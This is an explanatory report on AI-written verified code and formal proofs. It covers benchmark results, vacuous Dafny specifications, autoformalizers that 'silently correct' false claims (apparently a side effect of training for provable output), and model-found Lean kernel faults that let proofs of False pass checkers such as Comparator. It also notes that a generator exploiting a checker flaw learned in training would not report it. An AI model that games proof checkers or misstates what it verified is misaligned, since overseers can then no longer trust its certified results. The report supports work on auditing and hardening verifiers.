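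| Model | Code from description | Specification from description | Proof for given code | Full task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 57.2% | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 22.6% | 12.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 27.2% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.1% | 12.1% | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 82.5% | 0.4% | 4.6% | 0.2% |

GPT-5.5 solved the full task for about 7% of the LeetCode problems and 6% of the Codeforces problems. If its successes in code, specification and proof had been independent, its expected score would have been the product of the three rates, 7.7%, which is close to the 6.8% it achieved. On that assumption, perfect proofs would have raised its score to about 56%, while perfect specifications would have less than doubled it.

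On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 proved 20.5% of the given programs within ten independent attempts, and 48.5% with up to ten rounds of repair based on error messages.

In a smaller experiment on the full task, Erfan and colleagues gave seven open models contest problems to solve in Dafny. Nearly all attempts failed when the models received only the problem description. With a function signature and error messages, the best model, Gemma 4, solved ten of 11 problems (90.91%), which is compatible with a true success rate between about 59% and nearly 100%.

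#### What a comparison with coding tests can establish

The first and last columns of the VeriContest table cover the same models and problems, but the 97.5% is for passing tests, while the 6.8% is for the full task of specifying, writing and proving a program. A program can be correct even when the model fails the full task. GPT-5.5 probably wrote working code for most of the problems and then failed to specify or prove it. Passing the tests does not prove that a program is right for every input, although these tests are unusually thorough, averaging 246 correct cases per problem and covering over 99% of the verified code.

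The conditions also favored ordinary coding. The internet has many contest solutions in plain code but few Verus programs. GPT-5.5's score fell from 97.5% to 77.4% when it had to write code from the formal specification instead of the description, partly because models copied number types that exist only in Verus specifications into the running code. A programmer would also expect to see the verifier's messages, so a single attempt without feedback is a harsher test for proofs than for programs.

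The comparison shows that a model's skill at passing tests was a poor guide to its skill at writing proofs. On Codeforces problems, GPT-5.5's code passed the tests at least 98% of the time at every level of difficulty, but its success rate on proofs fell from 30.4% on the easiest group to 3.7% on the hardest.

The benchmark also leaves out most problems that are hard to verify. Xie and colleagues screened 3,654 candidates and kept 1,006, or 28%. They excluded 2,294 mainly because they needed features or data structures that Verus could not handle well, and another 354 because neither an AI agent nor an expert finished the proof in time. An ordinary coding test could have included many of these problems, so even with a perfect score on VeriContest, verified programming would cover a narrower range of problems than ordinary programming.

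### Proofs for nearly every VeriContest problem

Proof scores had risen by October 2026, when Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, reported Lean proofs for all 1,007 problems in a slightly different edition of the benchmark. They work for Asymptotic, which makes the verifier, Rust-Prover. It translates the Rust code and its specification into Lean, where AI agents using Claude Opus 5.5 prove the resulting theorems. Some specifications became several theorems, for a total of 1,325. Lean's kernel accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check, and none needed more than seven checks.

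This task required only proofs, and agents had much more help than Xie and colleagues had given. An agent could run Lean any number of times between official checks and consult worked examples and proofs of other theorems. To separate the model's contribution from that of the tools, Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. The Verus proofs had been public since May, so some of them may have been in the model's training data, but no Lean proofs of these theorems had been published.

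A test with ten of the Lean theorems gives clearer evidence that the models themselves had improved. Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of them in 43 attempts. With the same tools and instructions, its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at every setting except the lowest. Ten theorems is a small sample, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Lean's kernel checks a theorem about a translation of the Rust program, so users must also trust the translator and the restated specification. Serbanuta and colleagues ran 105 translated programs on 19,555 test cases and found no disagreement with the Rust originals. Tests validated 658 of the restated specifications. For the others, the company relied on further checks and on reviews by an AI agent, which covered only samples of some groups. Verus doesn't require translation into Lean, but its users must trust the solver.

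None of these experiments tests the full task, because the agents started from specifications that experts had written or corrected. GPT-5.5 had produced a satisfactory specification only 57% of the time.

### Larger and less convenient programs

Most of the new test programs in Ganguly and colleagues' October 2026 work are small, although the researchers describe the work as real-world code verification. An AI agent wrote Rust solutions to LeetCode problems, and the researchers translated them into Lean with Aeneas, which Rust-Prover also builds on. The six programs whose proofs they present in detail are 19 to 67 lines of Rust. They are realistic because the proofs have to deal with machine integers, array bounds and changing memory.

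One of these programs sorts the numbers in even positions upward and those in odd positions downward. The theorem is only that the program finishes without an error and returns a list of the original length, not that it sorts correctly. The proof still added 307 lines to the file for this 67-line program, because it had to cover six loops and show that every array access stayed within bounds. EasyProver never proved even that a merge sort of similar length, with eight loops, finishes without an error.

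EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements (52.7%) when given 30 minutes for each. It proved 84% of the statements about edge cases and 31% of the explicit contracts, which state what a function requires and guarantees.

This contrasts with the complete success on VeriContest, which used similar programs and a related translation. The choice of statements probably explains more of the difference than the time limit, which explains little because nine in ten VeriContest proofs took under nine minutes. Every VeriContest problem had already passed verification, and people had discarded those that did not pass. An AI agent wrote the statements that Ganguly and colleagues used. They removed any for which testing had found a counterexample, but some of the 943 unproved statements may still be false. The models and tools also differed.

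EasyProver did much better on NTP4VC, a collection of 600 logical conditions that arise in verifying real software. It proved 588 and disproved nine. General-purpose models had earlier solved at most 1.67% within eight attempts.

#### Theorems from existing repositories

VeriSoftBench contains proof tasks from existing Lean repositories on subjects such as compilers, type systems and circuits. To prove a theorem, a model has to find its way through the project's own definitions. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, tested coding agents on 100 tasks from 11 repositories:

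| Agent and model | Proved | Proved without disallowed axioms | Cost of all 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort | 93 | 82 | $69 |
| The same, with Lwin's framework | 100 | 88 | $62 |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 at high effort | 100 | 89 | $135 |
| The same, with Lwin's framework | 100 | 96 | $111 |

Lwin developed the framework, which adds Lean search tools and a second agent that reviews each finished proof. The agents also did well without it. Each configuration ran only once, so a difference of a few tasks may not mean much. Scores in the stricter column are lower because some of the repositories' own lemmas contain gaps or depend on extra axioms, and a proof that uses such a lemma has the same problem.

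These are single theorems from existing projects, most of which are formal models rather than applications in daily use. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) observes that Lean still has few real-world applications that can be run.

#### Whole repositories

Building a verified repository is harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents 43 Lean projects based on real repositories, of which 30 were written in Python and the rest in languages used for verification. The projects include data structures, blockchain protocols and distributed systems. An agent receives function signatures and specifications, and must write every function and prove every specification. The average project has 17 functions and 63 specifications.

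In results published in August 2026, the best agent fully solved 27 of the 43 repositories, or 63%. On ten of the repositories, every agent failed, even when given working code and asked only for proofs. A repository counts as a failure if even one specification is unproved, so an agent that proved each of 63 specifications with an independent probability of 0.99 would complete the repository only 53% of the time. The actual failures were concentrated in specifications that involve several modules, and on the hardest repositories the best agent proved nothing.

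Ye and colleagues found that letting agents choose the implementation helped on easier repositories, where they wrote simple code that met the same specifications. On harder ones, agents rewrote a function to make one proof easier, but this broke other proofs or stopped the project from compiling. An agent can repair a failed proof locally in a 30-line program, but in a repository the repair may require further changes elsewhere.

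### What a proof adds to the cost

The VeriContest programs allow a rough estimate of how much a proof adds to the cost of generating a program. The complete Lean run with Opus 5.5 cost $1,792, or about $1.78 per problem. GPT-5.5's entire VeriContest evaluation cost $987 and included at least 6,000 answers, so an average answer cost 16 cents or less. Adding a proof thus multiplied the cost by about ten, an increase of less than two dollars per problem, although the models and methods differ.

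Serbanuta and colleagues repeated the run with a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, trying every theorem first and Opus 5.5 trying only those that Luna failed to prove. The recorded cost fell further, to $643, or 64 cents per problem, though costs are missing for some sessions. The median time per proof rose from about three minutes to 32 minutes.

The proofs are longer than the programs. In VeriContest, the median problem has 33 lines of code, 26 of specification and 94 of proof. The proofs also need maintenance, since a change to the code may require a new proof.

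At $100 an hour, expert review costs over six times as much as the Lean proof. Xie and colleagues report that reviewing a problem's specification, code and proof took about seven minutes on average, or nearly $12 of an expert's time. An expert who skips the proof still has to read the specification, and in ordinary software someone usually has to write it first.

Verified code may also run more slowly if the generator uses a simple algorithm because it is easy to prove correct. A second round of generation can recover some of the speed. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, agents worked on 17 repositories that had been ported to Lean. They produced 92 rewritten functions, all faster than the originals in isolated speed tests, and proved each one equivalent to the Lean function it replaced. These proofs do not cover the port itself, so the faster version keeps any mistake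 the port introduced.

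## Audits of whether the certified statement is the intended one

Fermat's Last Theorem says that if n is at least 3, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Buzzard, writing in Xena, gives a Lean version that looks right at first glance:

```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In Lean, the natural numbers `ℕ` include zero. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because compiling only confirms that a statement is well formed.

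A mistake that makes a formal statement false is fairly harmless, since a sound checker will never accept a proof of it. Mistakes that make a statement too easy do more damage. Suppose 90 out of 100 formal statements are faithful, and mistakes have made 5 false and 5 too easy. A generator that proves 30% of the faithful statements and all of the easy ones produces 27 + 5 = 32 accepted proofs. About 16% of those proofs prove something other than what was intended, although only 5% of the statements were too easy.

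### Verified programs without postconditions

A program's specification can be so easy to meet that it doesn't constrain the result. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) point out that a single verification rate can hide this problem. They ask whether the verifier accepted the program, whether the program's postcondition refers to the separate file that holds the specification, and whether that specification captures what the user wanted.

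They began by reproducing a pipeline that other researchers had published in 2025. A model writes a program in Dafny, and a compiler translates it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 and made ten attempts at every problem in three sets of coding exercises:

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by Dafny (share of attempts) | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
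| Any postcondition (share of accepted) | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Postcondition tied to the separate specification (share of accepted) | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 1,539 of the 1,625 accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had proved properties such as termination for those programs, but nothing general about their answers. Much of this is due to the prompt, whose worked example, copied from the original pipeline, has no postcondition. The example instead lists sample results in `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes during verification and tests only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore fault the verification rate as a measure, not the pipeline. Most of the programs did work, judging by the basic tests, which 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passed. But a reader who saw only "99.1% verified" would assume that their correctness had been proved.

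The bottom row of the table needs more caution because a missing reference to a separate specification does not prove that a postcondition is empty. For a program that doubles a number, `ensures r == 2 * x` fully specifies the result, but it fails the check because it refers to no separately defined condition. Conversely, a postcondition that refers to a named condition passes even if that condition is always true. The 5.3% is therefore more reliable than the 1.9%.

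Vempaty and colleagues' own pipeline, VCG, rejects any component without such a reference. It also starts from Dafny, and in these tests it produced Rust. On MBPP-Rust, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On the LeetCode part of VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed. An example adapted from theirs shows how this can happen:

```dafny
predicate IsLargest(a: seq<int>, m: int) { m >= 0 }

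method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  ensures IsLargest(a, m)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

The postcondition uses a condition named `IsLargest`, and Dafny proves it, but the program returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. The name has no effect on the proof. Dafny uses only the definition, which any non-negative number satisfies.

Some of the hidden-test failures may have other causes, such as a faulty translation to Rust or an error in the tests, so the two percentages do not directly measure how often the specification was wrong.

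### Testing with wrong answers

Testing the specification itself is more direct than running hidden tests on the program. Xie and colleagues did this for VeriContest with a check called Post2Exe, which turns the postcondition into a small program and runs it on correct and wrong outputs. For the list 5, 3, 7, a good postcondition accepts 7 and rejects 0, but `IsLargest` accepts both, so it fails the check.

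The check can miss a faulty postcondition if the wrong answers it tries are too similar. For example, a postcondition requiring only that no element exceed the result would reject 0 but accept 9, so a test set whose wrong answers were all too small would not expose the fault.

Vempaty and colleagues applied this check, along with a check of the preconditions, to the 1,316 VeriContest programs that had passed both verification and hidden tests. Only 535 (41%) passed both checks. Most of the programs therefore had specifications that fell short in some way, so their proofs guaranteed less than the tests suggested.

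Models sometimes write better specifications than these. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) examined models' output for VeriFast, a verifier for programs that manipulate memory directly. Researchers inspected the output by hand and found that 92% of the preconditions and postconditions preserved the functional behavior. Only 31.4% of the attempts verified, so in that study the proof material was a bigger obstacle than the specification.

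#### False claims that turn into theorems

The same idea works for mathematics if the wrong answer goes in at the other end. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, gave autoformalization systems claims that were deliberately false, to find out whether the falsehood survived translation. Their method has four steps:

1. They take a correct step from a mathematical solution that people have checked.
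2. A language model changes the step slightly to make it false.
3. The system under test translates both versions into Lean.
4. An automatic prover tries to prove and to refute each translation.

If the false claim becomes a provable theorem, the system has made what Cornish and colleagues call a *silent correction*. If the true claim becomes a refutable statement, they call it *error induction*. They tested eight systems on 12,784 pairs. Three model judges rated an average of 97.8% of the altered steps as false, and the results of a human check of 219 items largely matched theirs.

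StepFun's translator received the false claim that 2 × 54 = 118 and silently corrected it, producing a theorem with the right answer, 108. Other changes were harder to spot. In a problem about a real number x with 3ˣ = 5, the false claim was that 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (it is 45). The Kimina translator declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Qwen Plus translated a false equation between fractions into natural numbers, where Lean rounds both fractions down to 0, which made the two sides equal. Claude Opus 4.7 once added the false equation as an assumption, so the conclusion followed immediately. The kernel would correctly accept the proof in all these cases.

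All four specialized translators made many silent corrections. The Goedel project's translator was the best at translating true claims, and on the three harder datasets it was also the most likely to make false ones provable. Cornish and colleagues suspect that these corrections are a side effect of training the systems to produce correct Lean proofs. This seems plausible, since rewarding provable statements would also reward repairing false ones. The four general-purpose models made fewer silent corrections, but they were instructed not to correct mistakes, which may account for part of the difference.

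Repairing a typing error helps someone who wants a known theorem proved, but it defeats the purpose of formalizing a chain of reasoning to find out whether it is sound, because the repair removes the mistake before Lean can reject it.

The method detects a mistranslation only if it changes a true claim to a false one or the reverse. A translator that rendered every true claim as 0 = 0 and every false one as 0 = 1 would score perfectly. The prover was also a small model with two attempts per statement, and translations it could neither prove nor refute were not counted as failures. The measured failure rates are therefore lower bounds.

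### Expert reading

Researchers calibrate these automatic methods against the judgment of experts, who also make mistakes. The best recent evidence on expert error comes from *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026). The team, which includes Buzzard, spent ten months translating the main results of 50 recent papers into Lean by hand. Team members reviewed each translation for missing assumptions, wrong edge cases and misreadings of the paper.

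They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit the finished statements. For 32 papers, the audits found nothing mathematically significant. For 11 papers (22%), they found mistakes in the Lean statement that the human reviewers had missed. The team confirmed and fixed these before publication, and nobody had reported another by October 2026.

For the remaining seven papers, the Lean statement was faithful but the printed theorem was false, because each paper left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. One theorem bounds a positive number above by an expression with the factor log ℓ. This factor is 0 when ℓ is 1, so the theorem needs ℓ to be at least 2. In these cases, Browning and colleagues followed the author's intention rather than the printed words. When they could not tell what an author meant, they asked. In some fields, they had to find out which of several definitions of "solution"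 or "Fourier transform" the paper was using.

Larger collections have also needed many corrections. Formal Conjectures, a repository focused on open problems, contained 3,604 statements in October 2026, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for mistranslations by then. That is about one fix for every seven statements, although some statements may have needed several.

Careful reading is slow. For another study, four experts spent about eight person-months marking up 460 statements phrase by phrase, with a second expert reviewing each one. That is roughly three hours per statement, much of it spent assembling the context, without which a reader can easily miss an error.

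### Proving that two versions are equivalent

If a trusted formal version of a statement already exists, a new version can be checked against it by proving that each implies the other. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) explain in *SemantEq* that this test accepts far too much. For example, "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are logically equivalent, because Mathlib contains proofs of both. To show that one implies the other, a prover can ignore the first and simply prove the second. A stronger prover can do this for more pairs, so the test gets worse as provers improve. When Li and colleagues asked a language model only for proofs that compile, it "proved" about two in five non-equivalent pairs equivalent under two of their four prompts.

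They therefore restrict the steps a proof may use to get from one version to the other. It may rearrange the logic, rewrite part of the statement using an equation or equivalence from the library, change variables, or weaken the statement in a few simple ways. Because weakening works in only one direction, the proof must include a chain of these steps from each version to the other. A program checks that the finished proof uses only these steps.

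Li and colleagues tested their search program on part of ProofNetVerif, a set of machine translations that people had compared with the original text. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) introduced the full set, in which only 1,142 of 3,752 translations (30%) were faithful. In the part they used, the search program accepted 242 of 369 equivalent pairs and none of the 934 non-equivalent pairs. An earlier method, BEq+, accepted 228 equivalent pairs and 10 non-equivalent pairs.

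A language model can also write the equivalence proof, and the program then decides whether to accept it. On another 407 equivalent pairs, this raised the number accepted from 266 to 330, and the program still accepted none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs. As with ordinary proofs, a better generator finds more equivalences without changing the standard for accepting them.

A rejection shows only that the search found no permitted chain. The more serious limitation is that the check needs a trusted version to compare with, and a translation that copies a mistake in that version will pass. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of this risk, an exercise from a linear algebra textbook. Earlier in the book, the author says that F stands for either the real or the complex numbers. The reference translation in ProofNet, an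 expert-curated benchmark, covered only the complex numbers, and other experts later judged it unfaithful.

### Language models as judges

Most new statements have no trusted formal version, so developers often ask a language model whether a translation matches its source. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) tested this practice on 227 statements from university textbooks. A translation passed if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

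An agent based on GPT-5.2, with search tools and error messages from Lean, produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements. The judges accepted translations for 57.7% of the statements. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but were not accepted, and found 54 wrong and 13 faithful. An expert confirmed that 95.7% of a sample of accepted translations were faithful. Correcting for both kinds of error puts the faithful share at about 61%, close to the judges' figure.

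Lean's error messages contributed most to the agent's high compilation rate, but the judges rejected nearly half of the additional translations that compiled because of them. An agent can make a statement compile by changing its meaning, and the compiler cannot detect the change.

Newer models do much better. With GPT-5.2 as the only judge, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had acceptable translations for 83% of the statements after one attempt, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of the two newer models' translations that compiled, but a closer review found real errors in only four of them. It also gave different grades to translations that Lean could prove equivalent.

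Those results do not show that translation is nearly solved. The closer review covered only rejected translations, so it could not find errors that GPT-5.2 had missed. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two reviewers, although Zhang and colleagues had first tested the review against human verdicts. And the statements come from textbooks, where most definitions are standard.

Feng and colleagues set a harder task. A model must link each phrase of the source to its counterpart in the translation, if there is one, and label each link faithful or unfaithful. A single unfaithful link makes the whole translation unfaithful. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models at finding defects, judged whole translations with an average accuracy of 93.1% over faithful and unfaithful items. But it found all the defects in only 34.3% of the defective translations and 4.5% of those with two or more defects. Its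 score for locating defects, which penalizes both missed defects and false reports, was 47.8%. Repeated attempts did not help much, because on average across the models, nearly two thirds of the defects went unnoticed in all three attempts.

A judge like this is useful for rejecting bad translations but much less useful for repairing them. If a translation has two defects and the judge reports only one, fixing that one still leaves the statement unfaithful.

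Models also tend to judge faithfulness without the context they need. Feng and colleagues withheld the surrounding text from 85 items whose faithfulness depended on it. Astra recognized only 28.2% of them as undecidable and usually supplied an assumption of its own. Given the missing text, it judged nearly all of them correctly. An evaluator therefore needs the source's definitions and conventions as well as the sentence under review. Even then, a model's score can reduce the work of review but does not establish that two statements mean the same thing, as Jiang and colleagues note of an earlier trained evaluator.

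### When the statement needs thousands of lines

A common reply is that reading a statement is still far less work than reading its proof, and for many theorems this is clearly true. Several statements about finite groups in Browning and colleagues' collection use only elementary terms, but their proofs depend on the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills over ten thousand pages. Buzzard writes that comparing a formal statement with the informal one is typically easy for a mathematician who knows Lean.

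Checking that a formal statement means what was intended is easy when a reviewed library already contains the definitions. The definition of "prime" in a Lean theorem needs no new inspection if it comes from Mathlib. Browning and colleagues examined all 207 papers that the *Annals of Mathematics* published in the volumes they covered, and judged that they could state the main results of only 40, or 19%, directly with Mathlib's existing definitions. For 30 papers, supplying the missing definitions would be a major research project. Results in symplectic geometry, Riemannian geometry and Lie theory are often essentially impossible to state with the existing definitions.

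When a library lacks the definitions a statement needs, the reader has to check those definitions too. The Hodge conjecture, an open problem about the shapes that polynomial equations define, takes a few lines to state in a textbook. According to Xena, a Lean version submitted to Formal Conjectures relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib lacks definitions such as the "cycle class map". An error in any definition that the statement uses could make the conjecture trivially true or false. Nobody knows which answer to expect, so a surprising proof might be a breakthrough or a sign of a bad definition.

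The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has announced as formally proved, is a similar case. The file with the statement draws on over 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, a library written by AI systems. About 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional groups that belong to no infinite family. As of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. A reader can skip the other 98% or so of the code, but 5,600 lines of dense definitions are still a lot to read. The referee of a paper does not have to check such definitions, because mathematicians agree on what the sporadic groups are.

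Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that this statement is right. According to the theorem, every finite simple group is on a certain list. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong and described some other group, the real one would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and a sound kernel would have rejected every proof. This argument works because mathematicians already know that the classification is true, and it doesn't rule out every mistake. If a definition were so loose that any group satisfied it, the list would trivially be complete.

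An author can test a new definition by trying to prove familiar facts from it. If one of those facts turns out to be false under the definition, the definition is wrong. Once a definition has passed such tests and entered a reviewed library, later theorems can use it without repeating the work of checking it. Browning and colleagues added most of the definitions they needed to Mathlib for this reason. However, a mistake that survives review affects every theorem that uses the definition.

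The reader also needs to check that the formal statement is the advertised theorem. By Xena's count, about 38 of the 290 OpenAI manuscripts with Lean code do not state the paper's main result in that code.

For software, reading the specification instead of the code saves less time, because the typical VeriContest specification is nearly as long as the program. But if the specification is right, the proof covers every permitted input. How much shorter the specification is depends on the task. Sorting is easy to describe however clever the algorithm, but a billing system with a hundred special rules needs a specification that includes them all.

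## Tests of the checkers themselves

A faithful statement doesn't help if the checker has a *soundness bug*, a fault that makes it accept a proof of a false statement. People who look for these bugs usually try to get a checker to accept a proof of `False`, Lean's name for a proposition with no valid proof. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a proof of `False` can be used to "prove" any theorem.

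In 2026, language models turned out to be good at this search. In March, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq, two in nanoda, an independent Lean proof checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and none in Lean's official kernel. Within five months, stronger models found several faults in Lean's kernel too.

### Two faults in July 2026

Patrick Hulin found the first fault with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on July 22. For one kind of declaration, the kernel had omitted a check that it applied to definitions and theorems, and the fix added that check. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a malicious program could use the fault to make the kernel accept a proof of any theorem, but only while running in the same process as the kernel. Because tactics are programs, a generator could hide such a program in the proof it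 submits. However, a program running in that process already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the fault gave attackers no new ability.

A purported disproof of the Collatz conjecture exposed the second fault. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published the purported disproof in Lean, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the fault on July 28. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

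Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the fault in a postmortem that the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. In definitions of certain data types, the kernel did not check arguments that the rest of the definition never used, so an ill-formed term could get through. De Moura classes this as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Lean's elaborator would have caught the bad term, but the "disproof" bypassed it and sent the definition directly to the kernel. The kernel, which normally protects users from a faulty elaborator, wrongly accepted the definition, and only its verdict counted.

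Lean's developers recommend a tool called Comparator for proofs that may be dishonest. It keeps the submitted program away from the kernel, which was enough to stop the first fault. But according to Lean's notes for the July 28 release, the second fault could be exploited even through Comparator, because the kernel only had to read the false proof.

### A false proof that passed two checkers

Nanoda performed the check that Lean's kernel had omitted, but the Collatz "disproof" still passed an older version of nanoda because that version failed to verify a name in a different kind of expression. Jeremy Chen had reported this unrelated fault, and the fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report on Lean. The "disproof" combined the two faults by using a term that Lean's kernel never inspected and the older nanoda accepted.

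A second checker can give less protection against someone who knows both checkers' faults than against chance errors. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one in a million of a generator's bad proofs. If their errors are independent, both accept only one bad proof in a trillion. That may be a fair estimate for proofs written without regard to the checkers. But someone who knows of a fault in each can write a single proof that exploits both and submit it every time. The risk then depends on whether both checkers have a usable fault at the same time, as two checkers did in July 2026.

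Faults in different checkers may also be discovered at around the same time. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report on nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggests that both faults were found then because models strong enough to find them had become available. De Moura still considers an independent kernel effective, since the false proof needed two separate faults, but only if users keep both checkers up to date. The current nanoda would have rejected the "disproof" even before Lean's fix.

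In August, a false proof passed both checkers through one and the same fault. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used the company's internal models to find three more routes to a proof of `False`. Lean's developers fixed them in a release on August 21, and Lean's notes for version 4.34.0 describe all three:

- The kernel stores the results of comparisons between terms. It combined them in a way that made some answers depend on the order of earlier comparisons. It now stores each result separately.
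- A function that decides whether a term is a proposition answered "no" for some terms that it should have rejected as malformed. It now rejects them.
- A counter in Lean's runtime, the software on which the kernel runs, could overflow and corrupt memory. The runtime now freezes any object whose counter overflows.

An OpenAI agent went on to write two different false proofs based on the comparison fault, so models can exploit a known fault as well as find a new one. The following table shows which checkers had the July fault behind the Collatz "disproof" and the three August faults:

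| Fault | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked arguments (July) | Affected | Not affected | Affected |
| Order of comparisons (August) | Affected | Not affected | Not reported |
| Test for propositions (August) | Affected | Affected | Believed unaffected |
| Memory corruption (August) | Affected | Not affected | Probably affected |

Lean4lean is a third checker, written in Lean itself. Its handling of data types is ported from the official kernel, so it has the same July fault. The last row is marked "probably" because it is inferred from the fact that programs written in Lean normally use Lean's runtime.

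According to Lean's notes for the August 21 release, a false proof based on the test for propositions passed both the official kernel and nanoda. Requiring all three checkers to agree would apparently have blocked any proof that exploited only one of these faults, but an attacker can combine them, as in the Collatz "disproof".

All three August faults need a deliberately constructed input, so they don't affect people who only check their own ordinary work. They matter for proofs from an untrusted source, such as a neural generator.

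### The case for attacking kernels in the open

De Moura argues that open attacks strengthen kernels, and the repairs in the summer of 2026 covered much more than the reported faults. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0, released on August 10, list twelve changes under kernel soundness. Five of them fixed soundness bugs, including the two from July, and most of the others added further checks. Two of the five bugs could let a false proof pass Comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

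The developers then added defenses against faults that nobody had reported. When someone defines a data type, the kernel generates rules for reasoning about it, and it used to install these rules without checking them. It now checks them, which affects only malformed definitions. It also no longer computes numbers larger than 128 megabytes. GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic on large numbers, is also part of the trusted base, and Lean now requires a newer version of it. Older versions have bugs that can produce wrong results in rare cases, and one of Lean's official Linux releases had used such a version.

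Readers can't tell from a list of repaired faults how many remain. Lean4lean dates from 2024 and shares the July fault, so the fault had probably been in the official kernel for years, and the March search missed it. Open attack also depends on attackers reporting what they find. Kumar and Selsam did, but a company with a false proof to sell would have reason not to, and a generator that discovers a trick during training won't report it.

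Formal proofs have an advantage over most other evidence because people can check them again. After each repair, anyone can run old proofs through the new kernel to see whether any depended on the fault. Mathlib, for example, passes version 4.35.0, which came out after all these repairs. Jiang and colleagues want researchers to record the exact proof environment behind every result. The Collatz case supports this, since nanoda's verdict on the same file changed within a week.

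### What each defense covers

#### Listing the axioms

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) presented a very short Lean "proof" of the theorem, which Lean marked as correct. The security company had found the underlying fault while trying out GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. The fault was a mismatch between two versions of a low-level function that extracts part of a string, not an error in the kernel. The logical definition, which the kernel uses, and the faster compiled code gave different results for certain extreme inputs. The "proof" used both versions on the same input and derived a contradiction.

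The compiled result entered the proof through `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and adds an axiom that the answer is right. The kernel then correctly checked a proof that relied on a false axiom. Anyone who ran the command that lists a theorem's axioms would have seen the extra one alongside Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's developers fixed the memory-safety part of the fault about three hours after the report and removed the mismatch within five days.

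Listing the axioms can't reveal a fault in the kernel, however, because a proof that exploits one may need no extra axiom.

#### Isolation and a trusted statement

A generator might also prove a different theorem with the same name, or change a definition so that the theorem becomes easy. Comparator guards against both. The user writes a *challenge* file, which states the theorem and leaves its proof as `sorry`, and the generator supplies a *solution* file with the same theorem and a proof. The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* explains what happens next:

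1. Comparator compiles the challenge in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can change, and exports the result as data.
2. It does the same with the solution.
3. It confirms that everything the theorem's statement refers to has the same definition in both files.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only axioms the user has permitted.
5. It passes the exported proof to Lean's kernel and, if the user wishes, to nanoda.

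The submitted program runs only in the second step, where it can't reach the kernel. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that a separate program can verify the exported proof without relying on the rest of Lean.

Comparator's guarantee depends on four conditions. The user has to trust the challenge file and everything it imports. The sandbox must work. The user must not have compiled the solution beforehand, because the solution could have altered the challenge during compilation. At least one of the kernels used must be correct, and Lean's own is the only one used unless the user has turned on nanoda.

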